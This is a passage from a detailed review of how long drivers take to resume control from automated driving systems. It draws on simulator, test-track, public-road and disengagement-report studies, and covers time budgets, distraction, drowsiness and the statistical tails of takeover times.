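The attentiveness explanation is plausible for drivers who choose when to look up. Körber's results partially test it, because half of the participants had no task and could watch the traffic build up. If attention compensated for the extra complexity, these drivers' takeover times should have risen less than the others'. From low to high traffic, however, takeover times rose by 0.94 and 1.00 seconds in the groups without a task and by 0.90 and 0.94 seconds in the groups that were talking.

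The reviews may also be measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a driver had to consider other road users when choosing what to do, for example because cars filled the lane the driver would otherwise have swerved into. The review of 51 studies used traffic volume. A busy road with a free lane beside the driver could raise alertness without making the decision harder. Conversely, traffic that clearly blocks every other lane leaves braking as the only option, and in Gold's experiment the average braking input came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the average steering input.

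Another possibility is that the experiments with heavy traffic differed in other ways. A regression across studies can only correct for differences that the reviewers recorded. This problem was modest in Zhang's data, where the simple comparison between conditions with and without relevant traffic gave a difference of 0.26 seconds, and correcting for other factors increased it to 0.43 seconds. The review of 51 studies also associates urgent requests with takeover times 36.7% longer, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the literature. Its reviewers may have defined urgency differently, but the result makes unrecorded differences between the studies more likely.

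The results may also differ between studies because the effect of traffic density levels off. Most of the slowdown in Körber's experiment occurred between low and medium traffic, and going from medium to heavy traffic added only 0.12 seconds. A study that compared only medium with heavy traffic could easily find no effect. Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* that two earlier experiments had used only an extremely high density. However, a plateau would not explain a reversed effect, in which drivers take over faster in heavier traffic.

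The experiments that varied only traffic deserve more weight, and on average they found slower takeovers in heavier traffic. A designer should therefore assume that a driver who has to choose between braking and changing lanes among other cars will need about half a second to a second longer. Drivers may still respond faster on busy roads when the right action is obvious.

### How much time researchers recommend

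Liang and colleagues compiled the time budgets that researchers tested and the ones they recommended afterwards. Each row below is one study. Where the researchers reported an average for each budget, the averages are listed in the same order as the budgets.

| Budgets tested (s) | Takeover time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Budget recommended (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | about 1.5 to 3.5 | 130 | 7 |
| 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 97 | 7 |
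| 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 120 | 7 or more |
| 7 | 1.91 to 4.28 | 120 | more than 7 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 72 | 7.5 |
| 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 110 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8 | — | 72 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 6.7, median 3.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 64 | 8 or more |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 60 | 15 |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | about 2.0 to 3.0 | — | 10 |

The recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, and much of this variation comes from which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough. Only four of the studies tested 10 seconds or more, so this table offers limited support for the regulation's minimum.

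Liang and colleagues also calculated how much time the recommendations leave after the takeover, which they call the takeover buffer. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. A driver needs this buffer to finish understanding the scene and carry out the maneuver.

Drivers given more time do not always respond more slowly. In one study, the average response time fell slightly when the time budget grew from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds, and in another it stayed between about 2 and 3 seconds with budgets of up to 60 seconds. Yet the drivers with the 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds, probably because the countdown told them how long they had. Drivers who aren't told their time budget have to judge the urgency from the warning and the view ahead.

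According to Liang and colleagues, very long time budgets can do harm. They describe an inverted U in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then decline gradually. In their account, the decline comes mainly from lost comfort and efficiency, while safety levels off once drivers have all the time they can use. Drivers may also ignore a very early request as a false alarm, which would be dangerous.

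Few data support the right-hand side of this curve. Liang and colleagues present it as a qualitative relationship and propose experiments to measure it. Only one study in the table tested more than 15 seconds, and another that they cite found that elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. The harm also depends on how the car uses the time, since a minute of alarms would annoy drivers but a calm notice a minute before an exit probably would not. Liang and colleagues favor time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation over a fixed one.

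### Why the average misleads

The 2.72-second figure is an average, not a minimum, and it does not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results could not support a general guideline on safe time budgets. People still sometimes read the figure as the time a driver needs. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), for example, describes it as generally considered the minimum time for a driver to regain control safely.

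One problem with the overall average is that it combines very different situations. Across the 520 conditions, urgent takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds and low-urgency ones 3.95 seconds. The overall average is low largely because researchers prefer to study emergencies, which account for 295 of the conditions.

The average also combines different definitions of takeover time, from deliberate steering or braking to the press of a button.

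Takeover times cluster at the low end and have a long tail to the right, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but there is no comparable limit on how long a driver may take. The shape of this distribution is the most important problem for safety. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, which describes a simulator study by German insurers, also notes that some drivers took longer than its stated times.

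An illustrative calculation shows how much the tail matters. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Let the mean be m = 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation s = 1.5 seconds. The logarithm then has

variance = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.269

mean = ln(m) − 0.269/2 = 0.859

The median is e^0.859, or 2.4 seconds, and about 40% of drivers take longer than the mean. The logarithm of 7 seconds is (ln(7) − 0.859) / 0.519 = 2.1 standard deviations above the mean logarithm, so 1.8% of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. The same calculation gives 0.3% above 10 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in seconds would put only 0.2% above 7 seconds and fewer than one in a million above 10.

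The assumed spread strongly affects the answer. The standard deviations in Körber's experiment ranged from 0.88 to 1.44 seconds, so 1.5 seconds is slightly high for a simple urgent takeover, though it may be too low for a mix of drivers and situations. The mean is 2.7 seconds in every row below.

| Standard deviation | Above 5 s | Above 7 s | Above 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.006% |
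| 1.5 s | 7.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.0 s | 10.3% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 seconds makes a takeover time above 10 seconds more than 150 times as likely, even though the average driver is no slower. With the values in the middle row, about 18,000 of every million takeovers would take longer than 7 seconds, and about 2,700 would take longer than 10. By 10 seconds, the car could already have begun its automatic stop under Regulation 157.

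Experiments provide little information about the slowest drivers. A typical study has around 20 participants, so it would probably include nobody from the slowest 1%. If the obstacle is 7 seconds ahead, the study also can't measure a takeover time of 9 seconds, because the driver would already have hit the obstacle. Drivers who never react would most need an automatic stop, but Zhang and colleagues note that researchers left such participants out of the averages.

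Takeover times measured in a simulator may be too long or too short. Participants know that they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower, but they also know that they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen, which may make them faster. Times measured in real cars can differ substantially. Simulators are probably more reliable for comparisons, such as how much holding a phone slows a driver, than for the exact number of seconds a car should allow. Almost none of these experiments included drivers who had fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such extreme cases, far beyond anything in their data, may be the ones that cause accidents.

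## Simulator studies of distraction and the quality of the takeover

Distracted drivers may get their hands back on the wheel almost as fast as attentive ones but drive worse in the seconds that follow. If this holds generally, a short takeover time is weak evidence of a safe takeover.

In *What determines the take-over time*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) argued that drivers who hear the request look up and reach for the wheel almost by reflex, while working out what the traffic is doing takes conscious effort. The two processes run in parallel, so distraction should delay and degrade drivers' decisions without delaying their reach for the wheel. This idea comes largely from experiments in a Mercedes-Benz driving simulator. The evidence supports it, with some gaps, for drivers who were looking at a fixed screen, but drivers who were holding something also took longer to reach the wheel.

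### How researchers judge a takeover

| Measure | What a poor value suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | The driver failed outright | Near misses |
| Minimum time to collision | The car came close to hitting something ahead | Danger to vehicles behind or alongside |
| Maximum braking | A late or startled response | Whether hard braking was the right choice |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | An abrupt swerve | A slow drift out of the lane |
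| Deviation from the lane center | Unsteady steering | Ignorance of nearby traffic |
| Mirror checks | The driver moved without looking | Whether the driver understood the view |

These measures can rank the same two drivers in opposite orders. Take the car from the earlier example, which approaches a blocked lane 240 meters ahead at 30 m/s. Anna brakes at 6 m/s² after 2 seconds without looking behind her, and stops 105 meters short of the blockage. Ben checks his mirrors, starts to steer after 3 seconds and spends 4 seconds changing lanes. If his sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, its peak is

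a = 2πw / T²

where w is the width of the lane and T the duration of the lane change. For a lane of 3.5 meters this gives 1.4 m/s², which is gentle. A lane change in 2 seconds would have needed 5.5 m/s².

Anna's time to collision never falls below 6 seconds, while Ben's falls to 1 second before he leaves the blocked lane. Anna is much safer by this measure and also has the shorter takeover time, but her braking is the more dangerous choice if a truck is close behind her.

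Mirror checks are also hard to interpret. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers with longer takeover times tended to check their side mirrors more extensively, but some of these drivers may have been careful and others confused. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, point out that findings from different studies are hard to combine because researchers have no standard set of measures.

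### Tasks that occupy the eyes

In a 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, 89 drivers typed short texts and searched the internet on a fixed display, using a rotary knob that required little manual effort. Their automated car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. After about 26 minutes and two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle and the automated car issued a takeover request. A convoy blocked the left lane, so only braking could prevent a crash. The automated car started braking gently by itself, which gave drivers 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision if they did nothing.

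The researchers then sorted the drivers into three groups by how they had divided their gaze in the minute before the request.

| Group | Longest time without looking at the road | Share of time looking at the road | First braking | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (20 drivers) | 44.4 s | 1% | 2.31 s | 45% |
| Medium-risk (36 drivers) | 20.8 s | 5% | 1.86 s | — |
| Low-risk (33 drivers) | 8.6 s | 13% | 1.63 s | 15% |

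Drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average, with no significant difference between the groups. But the high-risk drivers braked 0.7 seconds later than the low-risk drivers and crashed three times as often. All but two of the crashes were with vehicles in the left lane, so most of the drivers who crashed had moved in time to miss the obstacle but had steered into an occupied lane.

This experiment shows that long glances away predict a poor takeover, but not that they cause it. The drivers chose how often to look up, and people who look up often may be more careful in other ways. The groups did not differ significantly in age, annual mileage or experience with assistance systems, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations but not personality or driving style.

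A second experiment avoided this problem by assigning tasks at random. In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues had 68 drivers answer an email, read a news article or watch a video on a touchscreen in the center console, while 11 others had no task. In a bend, the lane markings faded and the car issued a takeover request. The automation switched off after 4 seconds unless the driver acted sooner, and a side wind then pushed the car left.

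The time drivers took to touch the wheel did not differ significantly between the groups. In the 10 seconds after the takeover, drivers without a task strayed 20 cm from the lane center on average, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading and 29 cm for those who had been watching a video. Drivers who had been reading also had slightly higher sideways acceleration. Nobody crashed, and an extra 8 or 9 cm is a small error in a lane that leaves most cars nearly a meter on each side. It would matter more beside a truck or in a narrow lane at roadworks.

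Later in the same drive, the car slowed to 80 km/h about a kilometer before roadworks where the lane ended. Of the drivers without a task, 36% took over before any request, compared with 11% of the email writers, 5% of the video watchers and none of the readers. Drivers without a task took control an average of 414 meters before the end of the lane, compared with 154 meters for readers. A few very early takeovers raise the first average, but the result suggests that attentive drivers can see the problem coming and may not need the request, a benefit that reaction times don't measure.

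Other researchers found weaker effects. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues reviewed the literature in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They describe an experiment by Gold in which drivers doing a visual search took about half a second longer than drivers doing a memory task, and came closer to a collision. But when Gold modeled data from a series of simulator studies, visual distraction did not significantly affect any measure of the takeover. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a screen mounted near the windshield lets drivers glance at the road quickly and keep some awareness of the traffic.

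### Tasks that occupy the hands or change the driver's posture

In *Why is steering not the same as braking?* (2017), Zeeb and colleagues had one group of drivers read a long text on a handheld tablet and another read the same text on a tablet mounted in the car, so that they could compare drivers whose hands were doing different things. A control group had no task. Each of the 95 drivers faced one takeover that required steering against a side wind and one that required braking behind a car that cut in. These are the averages for the steering takeover.

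| Measure | No task | Mounted tablet | Handheld tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | — | 0.95 s | 1.32 s |
| First touch of the wheel | 1.17 s | 1.48 s | 2.19 s |
| First steering | 1.98 s | 2.25 s | 2.80 s |
| Largest deviation from the lane center | 0.83 m | 0.97 m | 1.37 m |

Drivers holding the tablet returned their hands to the wheel 0.7 seconds later and steered more than half a second later. They also took longer to look at the road, because about a third of them put the tablet away first. These drivers looked up after 2.04 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for those who put it aside while taking over. They also strayed farther from the lane center, by a maximum of 1.83 meters on average, which puts the middle of the car almost on the line in a 3.75-meter lane.

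Holding the tablet affected braking less. Drivers with a handheld tablet braked after 3.13 seconds and those with a mounted one after 2.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smallest gap to the car in front was 8.5 meters with the handheld tablet and 11.0 with the mounted one, a borderline result. Braking may have been less affected because holding a tablet occupies the hands but not the feet. An experiment by Gold, described in the review by Jarosch and colleagues, fits this explanation. Drivers with their hands in a bag of toy shapes took about 0.7 seconds longer than other drivers to take over when they had to change lanes, but no longer when they had to stop.

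Turning around in the seat probably delays a takeover more than holding a device does. Jarosch and colleagues report an average takeover time of 5.1 seconds for people who were searching a bag on the back seat, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for people facing forward. This result comes from a drive on real roads, and the reviewers found too few studies of posture to generalize.

Some drivers have their hands free to take over but are reluctant to stop their task. In another experiment from the review, Wandtner and colleagues paid people for every text message they finished and issued the takeover request just before the end of a message. Drivers carried on with about 70% of the messages and took over with one hand on the wheel. Their lane keeping suffered, although the road was empty and they had 8 seconds. In a literature review, TRL (2021), a British transport research organization, also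 notes that drivers sometimes use the available time to finish their task. Reaction times improved when the car blanked the screen as it issued the request. This supports the rule in Regulation 157 that suspends tasks on built-in displays.

### Tasks that occupy the mind

Purely mental tasks have the least consistent effects. Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues (2014) compared a visual search with the 2-back task, in which people compare each item in a sequence with the one two steps earlier. Jarosch and colleagues report that takeover times in several critical scenarios did not differ significantly between the tasks, but crashes were more frequent after the visual search. Radlmayr and colleagues still concluded that a demanding mental task can impair a takeover about as much as a visual one. They also varied the traffic, and Zeeb and colleagues cite their experiment as evidence that more complex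 driving situations make takeovers worse.

In other experiments, mental tasks did not measurably worsen takeovers. The Twenty Questions conversation changed where drivers looked but did not significantly affect the quality of the takeover. In a simulator experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, drivers on a phone call braked faster in an emergency than drivers with nothing to do, perhaps because the call had kept them alert.

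The tablet experiment tested mental load by having drivers either read a text or proofread it for spelling mistakes. Proofreaders rated their task as clearly more demanding. They steered 0.27 seconds later than readers, but this difference and those in lane keeping were too small to rule out chance. Proofreaders did no worse than readers in the braking takeover. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that drivers who are absorbed in a task brake spontaneously to gain time, which would hide a delay in deciding what to do.

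They also report that readers and proofreaders touched the wheel later than drivers without a task, by half a second among the readers, and discuss the delay as an effect of mental load. But half of the readers and proofreaders were holding the tablet, so part of the delay came from having their hands occupied. Among drivers with a mounted tablet, the delay was 0.31 seconds and fell just short of statistical significance.

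The 2016 experiment had only 11 drivers without a task and could reliably detect only large effects, so it cannot show that distracted drivers reach the wheel as fast as undistracted ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that a driver looking at a fixed screen is at most a few tenths of a second slower to reach it.

### Pooled results

Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments from 48 articles, out of an initial 8,446. They considered only Level 3 automation, as Shi and Bengler (2022) note, whereas other meta-analyses also included Level 2. Weaver and DeLucia found that non-driving tasks degrade takeovers, particularly when they draw on the same resources as driving. Watching a film, for example, uses the eyes, which the driver needs to see the road.

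They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers, and no effect from giving drivers extra information during the takeover. They still recommended that designers focus on giving drivers more time. This recommendation rests on less evidence than their finding about distraction, but it may still be sound, because drivers use some of the extra time before they act, which reduces its measured benefit.

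Jarosch and colleagues read the literature more cautiously. They attribute practically relevant effects only to tasks that leave drivers far from the state they need to be in, such as being unable to perceive the request or reach the controls. They found the effects of visual and mental load inconsistent across studies. TRL similarly concluded that tasks slow takeovers and reduce their quality, but that the impact of devices in the center console is unclear.

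These conclusions are compatible. Most single experiments are too small to detect a modest effect, but combining 51 of them can reveal it. The scenario can also hide the effect. In a calm takeover, an attentive driver may wait as long as a distracted one before reacting, and in a severe emergency, everybody reacts as fast as possible, so small differences disappear. A designer can reasonably treat handheld objects and a twisted posture as clear hazards, and a fixed screen as a smaller hazard that matters most when the driver has to choose between several maneuvers.

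### How long poor control lasts

Most experiments end too early to show when a driver is fully back in control. Zeeb and colleagues analyzed lane keeping for 10 seconds in one experiment and for 7 seconds in another.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for longer in *Transition to manual*. In their simulator, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. In both cases drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. Their control was better when the automation switched off at regular intervals, presumably because they expected it.

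At 108 km/h a car covers more than a kilometer in 40 seconds. Unsteady steering within the lane rarely causes a crash on an empty road, so the driver is not necessarily dangerous for the whole distance. But the period extends far beyond the takeover time, and a driver who has not yet settled would have to respond to any second hazard, such as a sudden queue. This is an argument for the gradual transfer of control that some governments have proposed for Regulation 185, and for keeping emergency braking active after the handover.

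### Drowsiness and sleep

A driver with nothing to do gets drowsy. Schömig and colleagues, whose work Jarosch and colleagues review, compared people who played a quiz during 15 minutes of automated driving with people who had no task and people who drove manually. Drowsiness stayed low in the quiz group and clearly increased in the other two. The increase did not measurably affect the quality of the takeover, perhaps because the drive lasted only 15 minutes.

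Jarosch ran two experiments with longer drives. Participants did either an activating quiz or a monotonous monitoring task until they received a takeover request in a critical situation. After 25 minutes, the two groups performed alike. After 50 minutes, the monitoring group took longer than the quiz group to look at the road (1.18 seconds versus 0.85) and to brake (2.33 seconds versus 1.71). Four participants in the monitoring group crashed, compared with two in the quiz group, but this difference is too small to mean much.

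Drowsiness complicates the case for banning all non-driving tasks. A quiz takes the driver's attention off the road but keeps the driver awake, and on a long motorway trip drowsiness could be the greater danger. The safest task may be a moderately interesting one on a fixed screen that the car can switch off.

Sleep is a different problem because a sleeping driver has to wake up before any of the other steps can begin. People are often groggy and slow to think for several minutes after waking, which sleep researchers call sleep inertia. A driver in this state could probably pass the attentiveness check in Regulation 157 by holding the wheel and looking ahead within 10 seconds, but still be unfit to judge a gap in traffic. Results from drowsy participants do not apply to sleeping drivers, since a drowsy person is still partly aware of the situation.

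### Silent failures

If the automation fails without a takeover request, a distracted driver has to notice the problem. The gaze data from the 2015 experiment suggest how long that could take. In the high-risk group, a single look at the display lasted 30.4 seconds on average. If the automation fails at a random moment during such a look, the driver will keep looking at the display for at least another 15 seconds on average, during which the car covers about 500 meters at 120 km/h. In the low-risk group, the average look lasted 3.9 seconds, so the corresponding figures are about 2 seconds and 66 meters.

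These figures are only illustrative. A lurch or a rumble strip could alert the driver sooner, but drivers may not notice a slow drift at first, because their glances at the road lasted only about 0.6 seconds. Their habits were also reasonable, since the researchers had told them that the car would issue a request when it met a situation it could not handle.

A takeover request that the driver fails to notice has a similar effect to a silent failure, in which the car issues no request. Naujoks and colleagues tested purely visual takeover requests on drivers who were busy with a visual task. According to Jarosch and colleagues, the slowest 5% of responses took more than 20.1 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when the signal was not purely visual. If a request goes unnoticed, the car can still detect that the driver has not responded and start its minimal risk maneuver. It cannot do this after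 a silent failure. A driver who looks up often can help in that case, though Level 3 does not require this, as can a separate safety system that does not depend on the part that failed.

### How the takeover feels to the driver

Drivers' own ratings of distraction are a poor substitute for measurements of their performance. In the 2016 experiment, participants rated email as the most distracting of the three tasks (15.8 points out of 20) and video as the least (10.1). But the video watchers took over late and drifted, while the email writers did not differ significantly from drivers without a task. Writing an email may have kept drivers more alert than watching a film, or people may be bad at judging what distracts them.

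Liang, Kästle and colleagues examined the difference between perceived and measured takeover quality in more detail. Their 57 participants each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, always 7 seconds before reaching a crash. The nine scenarios combined three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task. After each takeover, participants rated whether they had had enough time, how worried they had been about an accident, and how satisfied they were with their performance. The simulator recorded the minimum time to collision, the largest steering angle, and the strongest acceleration and braking.

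The researchers then trained a machine learning model to predict each result from the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They tested whether adding situational awareness and spare capacity improved the predictions. Situational awareness is how well a driver perceives and understands the surroundings, and spare capacity is the driver's ability to handle the task minus its demands. They estimated both from questionnaires and eye movements.

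Situational awareness mainly improved predictions of how quickly drivers looked up and pressed the button for manual control. Spare capacity mattered more for takeover time and for the quality of the takeover, both as drivers perceived it and as measured. This broadly fits the distinction between reflexes and decisions, although awareness affected the fast responses, which Zeeb and colleagues had expected to be largely independent of the driver's state of mind.

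Adding spare capacity to the model reduced its error in predicting perceived risk by 26%, but neither factor significantly improved predictions of whether drivers felt they had enough time. The drivers' characteristics accounted for most of what the model could explain about that second rating. Drivers who wanted more time tended to be male, older, less patient and less trusting of the automation. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so complaints about too little time may depend more on the driver than on the takeover.

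The link between spare capacity and perceived risk is less convincing than it looks, because participants rated their ability, the difficulty of the takeover and their worry in the same questionnaire. Somebody who felt overwhelmed would probably give unfavorable ratings on all three, even if the car's path was safe.

### What a simulator cannot show

Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may take a task more seriously than the road. In the 2015 experiment, looks at the display lasted 12.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds in a field study of manual drivers entering addresses. Automation explains some of this difference, but Zeeb and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of danger and their encouragement of participants to do the tasks may have contributed. Drivers who can choose their own task may also behave differently. In Zeeb's doctoral research, drivers who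 chose their task took over after 2.4 seconds in a critical situation, compared with 3 seconds for those assigned the same type of task.

Takeover requests also come far more often in simulators than they would on the road. Drivers in the 2016 experiment received four in half an hour, and Liang, Kästle and colleagues issued each one within a minute of the start of a session. Participants soon learn what to expect. Between the first and fourth takeovers in the 2016 experiment, the time to the first look at the road fell from 1.17 to 0.89 seconds. People who had never used adaptive cruise control got faster, while regular users were equally fast both times.

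Other features of the experiments make takeovers look more dangerous than they would be on the road. In their 2015 study, Zeeb and colleagues switched off the car's collision avoidance and designed an emergency that not every driver could handle, so the 45% crash rate is useful for comparing groups but not for predicting real crashes. Jarosch and colleagues point out that many simulated systems lack the safety functions of a production car, including the minimal risk maneuver. In those experiments, a driver who responds too late crashes, even though a real car might already have begun to stop.

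## Takeovers measured on test tracks and public roads

In both real cars and simulators, most drivers resume control within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. Average takeover times differ between the two settings, but neither is consistently longer.

Evidence from real cars is scarce. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) listed 13 notable experiments on handing control back to a driver in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, and 11 of them had used only simulators. Researchers cannot ethically stage the most important case, in which an ordinary driver is distracted while heading for a real obstacle at motorway speed, so each real-car experiment leaves out the real obstacle, the motorway speed, the distraction or the ordinary driver.

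### The same request in a simulator and in a Tesla

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers on the road with takeovers in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways using Autopilot, its Level 2 assistance system, and 26 people drove in the simulator. The simulator group's size, ages and range of takeover times match those in Eriksson and Stanton's earlier experiment. Both groups drove at up to 113 km/h and received the same request to resume control, shown as a picture and spoken aloud. They had no non-driving task and no hazard to avoid, and the researchers told them to respond only when they felt it was safe.

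| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to give control to the automation | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers on the road resumed control about a third faster than those in the simulator. Real danger may have made them more alert. Eriksson and colleagues think this explains most of the difference, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found gaps of a similar size. But the groups also differed in other ways. The Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen in the center console. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and used assistance systems before.

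The researchers concluded that simulators have "relative validity", meaning they correctly show the direction and relative size of an effect even if the absolute values are wrong. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the two settings. They calculated it by matching each Tesla driver with a similar simulator driver, sorting each group's times from fastest to slowest, and correlating the two sorted lists. This method usually produces a strong correlation even for unrelated data, because both sorted lists rise. The result still suggests the two distributions have a similar shape, including a long tail of slow responses.

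The study does not show that factors that slow drivers in a simulator also slow them on the road. Testing that requires at least two conditions in each setting, and the only two compared in this study were taking control and giving it up. In the simulator, drivers took 0.36 seconds longer to take control than to give it up, while on the road they took 0.10 seconds less. Such small differences could be due to chance, but they do not support the claim of relative validity.

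### A hidden driver on a test track

Researchers can study distracted drivers in a real car by using a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden human driver imitates the automation. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, installed a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the back of a Volvo XC90, out of the participant's sight. The 48 participants, Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving, followed another car around a rural test track near Gothenburg at 50 to 70 km/h for half an hour.

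Of the 48 drivers, 33 experienced the simulated automation and were free to do other things, such as read a magazine or use a phone or a mounted tablet. The other 15 steered by themselves and used adaptive cruise control. At the end, the car in front swerved and revealed a stationary balloon car 3 seconds ahead. The automation had issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the balloon car, so drivers had at least 6 seconds to prepare before the swerve. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds.

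| Average time after the request | Request 9 s before | Request 18 s before |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.78 s | 0.76 s |
| First touch of the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |

The Volvo drivers responded more slowly than drivers in many simulator experiments. Even the drivers holding a tablet in Zeeb's simulator looked at the road after 1.32 seconds and touched the wheel after 2.19 seconds. The Volvo drivers faced no immediate danger when the request came, and the display probably held their attention because it showed a bar counting down the 6 seconds they had to respond. Six of the 33 switched off the automation before looking at the road ahead.

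Three drivers, all given the earlier request, needed 10 seconds or more. Two missed the buttons or released them too soon. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these drivers would probably have responded too late or crashed if the request had come 9 seconds before the obstacle. They also point out that under Regulation 157 the automatic stop could have begun before all the drivers had taken over.

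No driver in the Volvo test hit the balloon car. Drivers who received the late request swerved and braked about 1.2 times as hard as those using cruise control, whereas Gold's simulator drivers had two to three times the acceleration of manual drivers. The timing of the request also differed, so these results don't show that simulators exaggerate the danger. Gold's drivers heard the request when the accident came into view, while the Volvo drivers already had their hands on the wheel when the obstacle appeared.

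The extra 9 seconds helped drivers understand the situation. With the early request, 12 of 16 drivers noticed the balloon car before the car in front swerved, compared with 6 of 17 with the late request. The early group also started steering 3.2 seconds before reaching the balloon car, compared with 2.5 seconds for the late group. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the earlier steering to precautionary braking by the early group. The recorded speeds support this explanation, but the paper's count of drivers who braked before the swerve is evidence against it.

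In an earlier experiment by Victor and colleagues with the same obstacle, participants instead supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes, and the car gave no warning. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, about a third of them crashed, and those who did had expected the car to act. Of these track experiments, this one is the closest to a silent failure. Drivers using cruise control also received no warning, but all of them avoided the obstacle, probably because they were already steering and knew that the car would not steer for them. The risk after a missing request may therefore depend on what drivers believe the car can do, as well as on where they are looking.

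Blanco and colleagues (2015) also studied non-driving tasks on a closed track. According to Favaro and colleagues' overview, participants wrote emails, set up a navigation system or searched the internet, and took between 0.7 and 3.6 seconds on average to make their first input. The overview gives neither the sample size nor the speed. It reports that drivers received a warning 30 seconds before the automation switched off, so these times provide little evidence about takeovers without notice.

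### Prototypes and professional test drivers

The European project L3Pilot, which also funded Pipkorn's experiment, tested prototype systems on public roads. Wang and Zhou (2026) compare datasets in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* and note that L3Pilot's open data consist of processed indicators, not recordings of individual takeovers. Outside researchers therefore cannot use these data to find out what a driver was doing during a slow takeover.

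Companies that test prototypes have published more takeover times. California requires them to file annual reports on disengagements, which are occasions when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), early reports had to state how long the driver took to take manual control.

Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" problems in semi-autonomous vehicles*, reported on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The mean time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 at another. From these data Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator average of 2.72. A simple average of the four manufacturers' means would be at least 1.40 seconds, so Liang and colleagues must have given more weight to manufacturers with more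 takeovers. On that basis, the slowest manufacturer accounts for at most about 14% of the takeovers.

These times describe trained test drivers rather than ordinary drivers. California's rules required them to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over immediately. They had no film or phone to put aside, and they already knew what the traffic was doing. Their task was closer to manual driving, in which people take about 1 second to respond to a sudden event, according to a review that Eriksson and colleagues cite. Google's test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds over 272 events.

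The nearly fourfold gap between manufacturers is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect different drivers, kinds of disengagement or ways of measuring the time.

A designer who relied on the test drivers' average would greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h issues a takeover request 5 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The formula from the earlier example gives a required deceleration of 3.9 m/s² for a driver who brakes after 1.14 seconds, and 6.6 m/s², which is emergency braking, for one who brakes after the simulator average of 2.72 seconds.

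### Recordings of ordinary owners

Wang and Zhou described a much larger set of 16,446 takeovers from everyday driving, by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, all with Level 2 assistance. The recordings come from volunteers and from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida. They were made with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can either control the car or only record while the factory system drives. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the assistance switched off.

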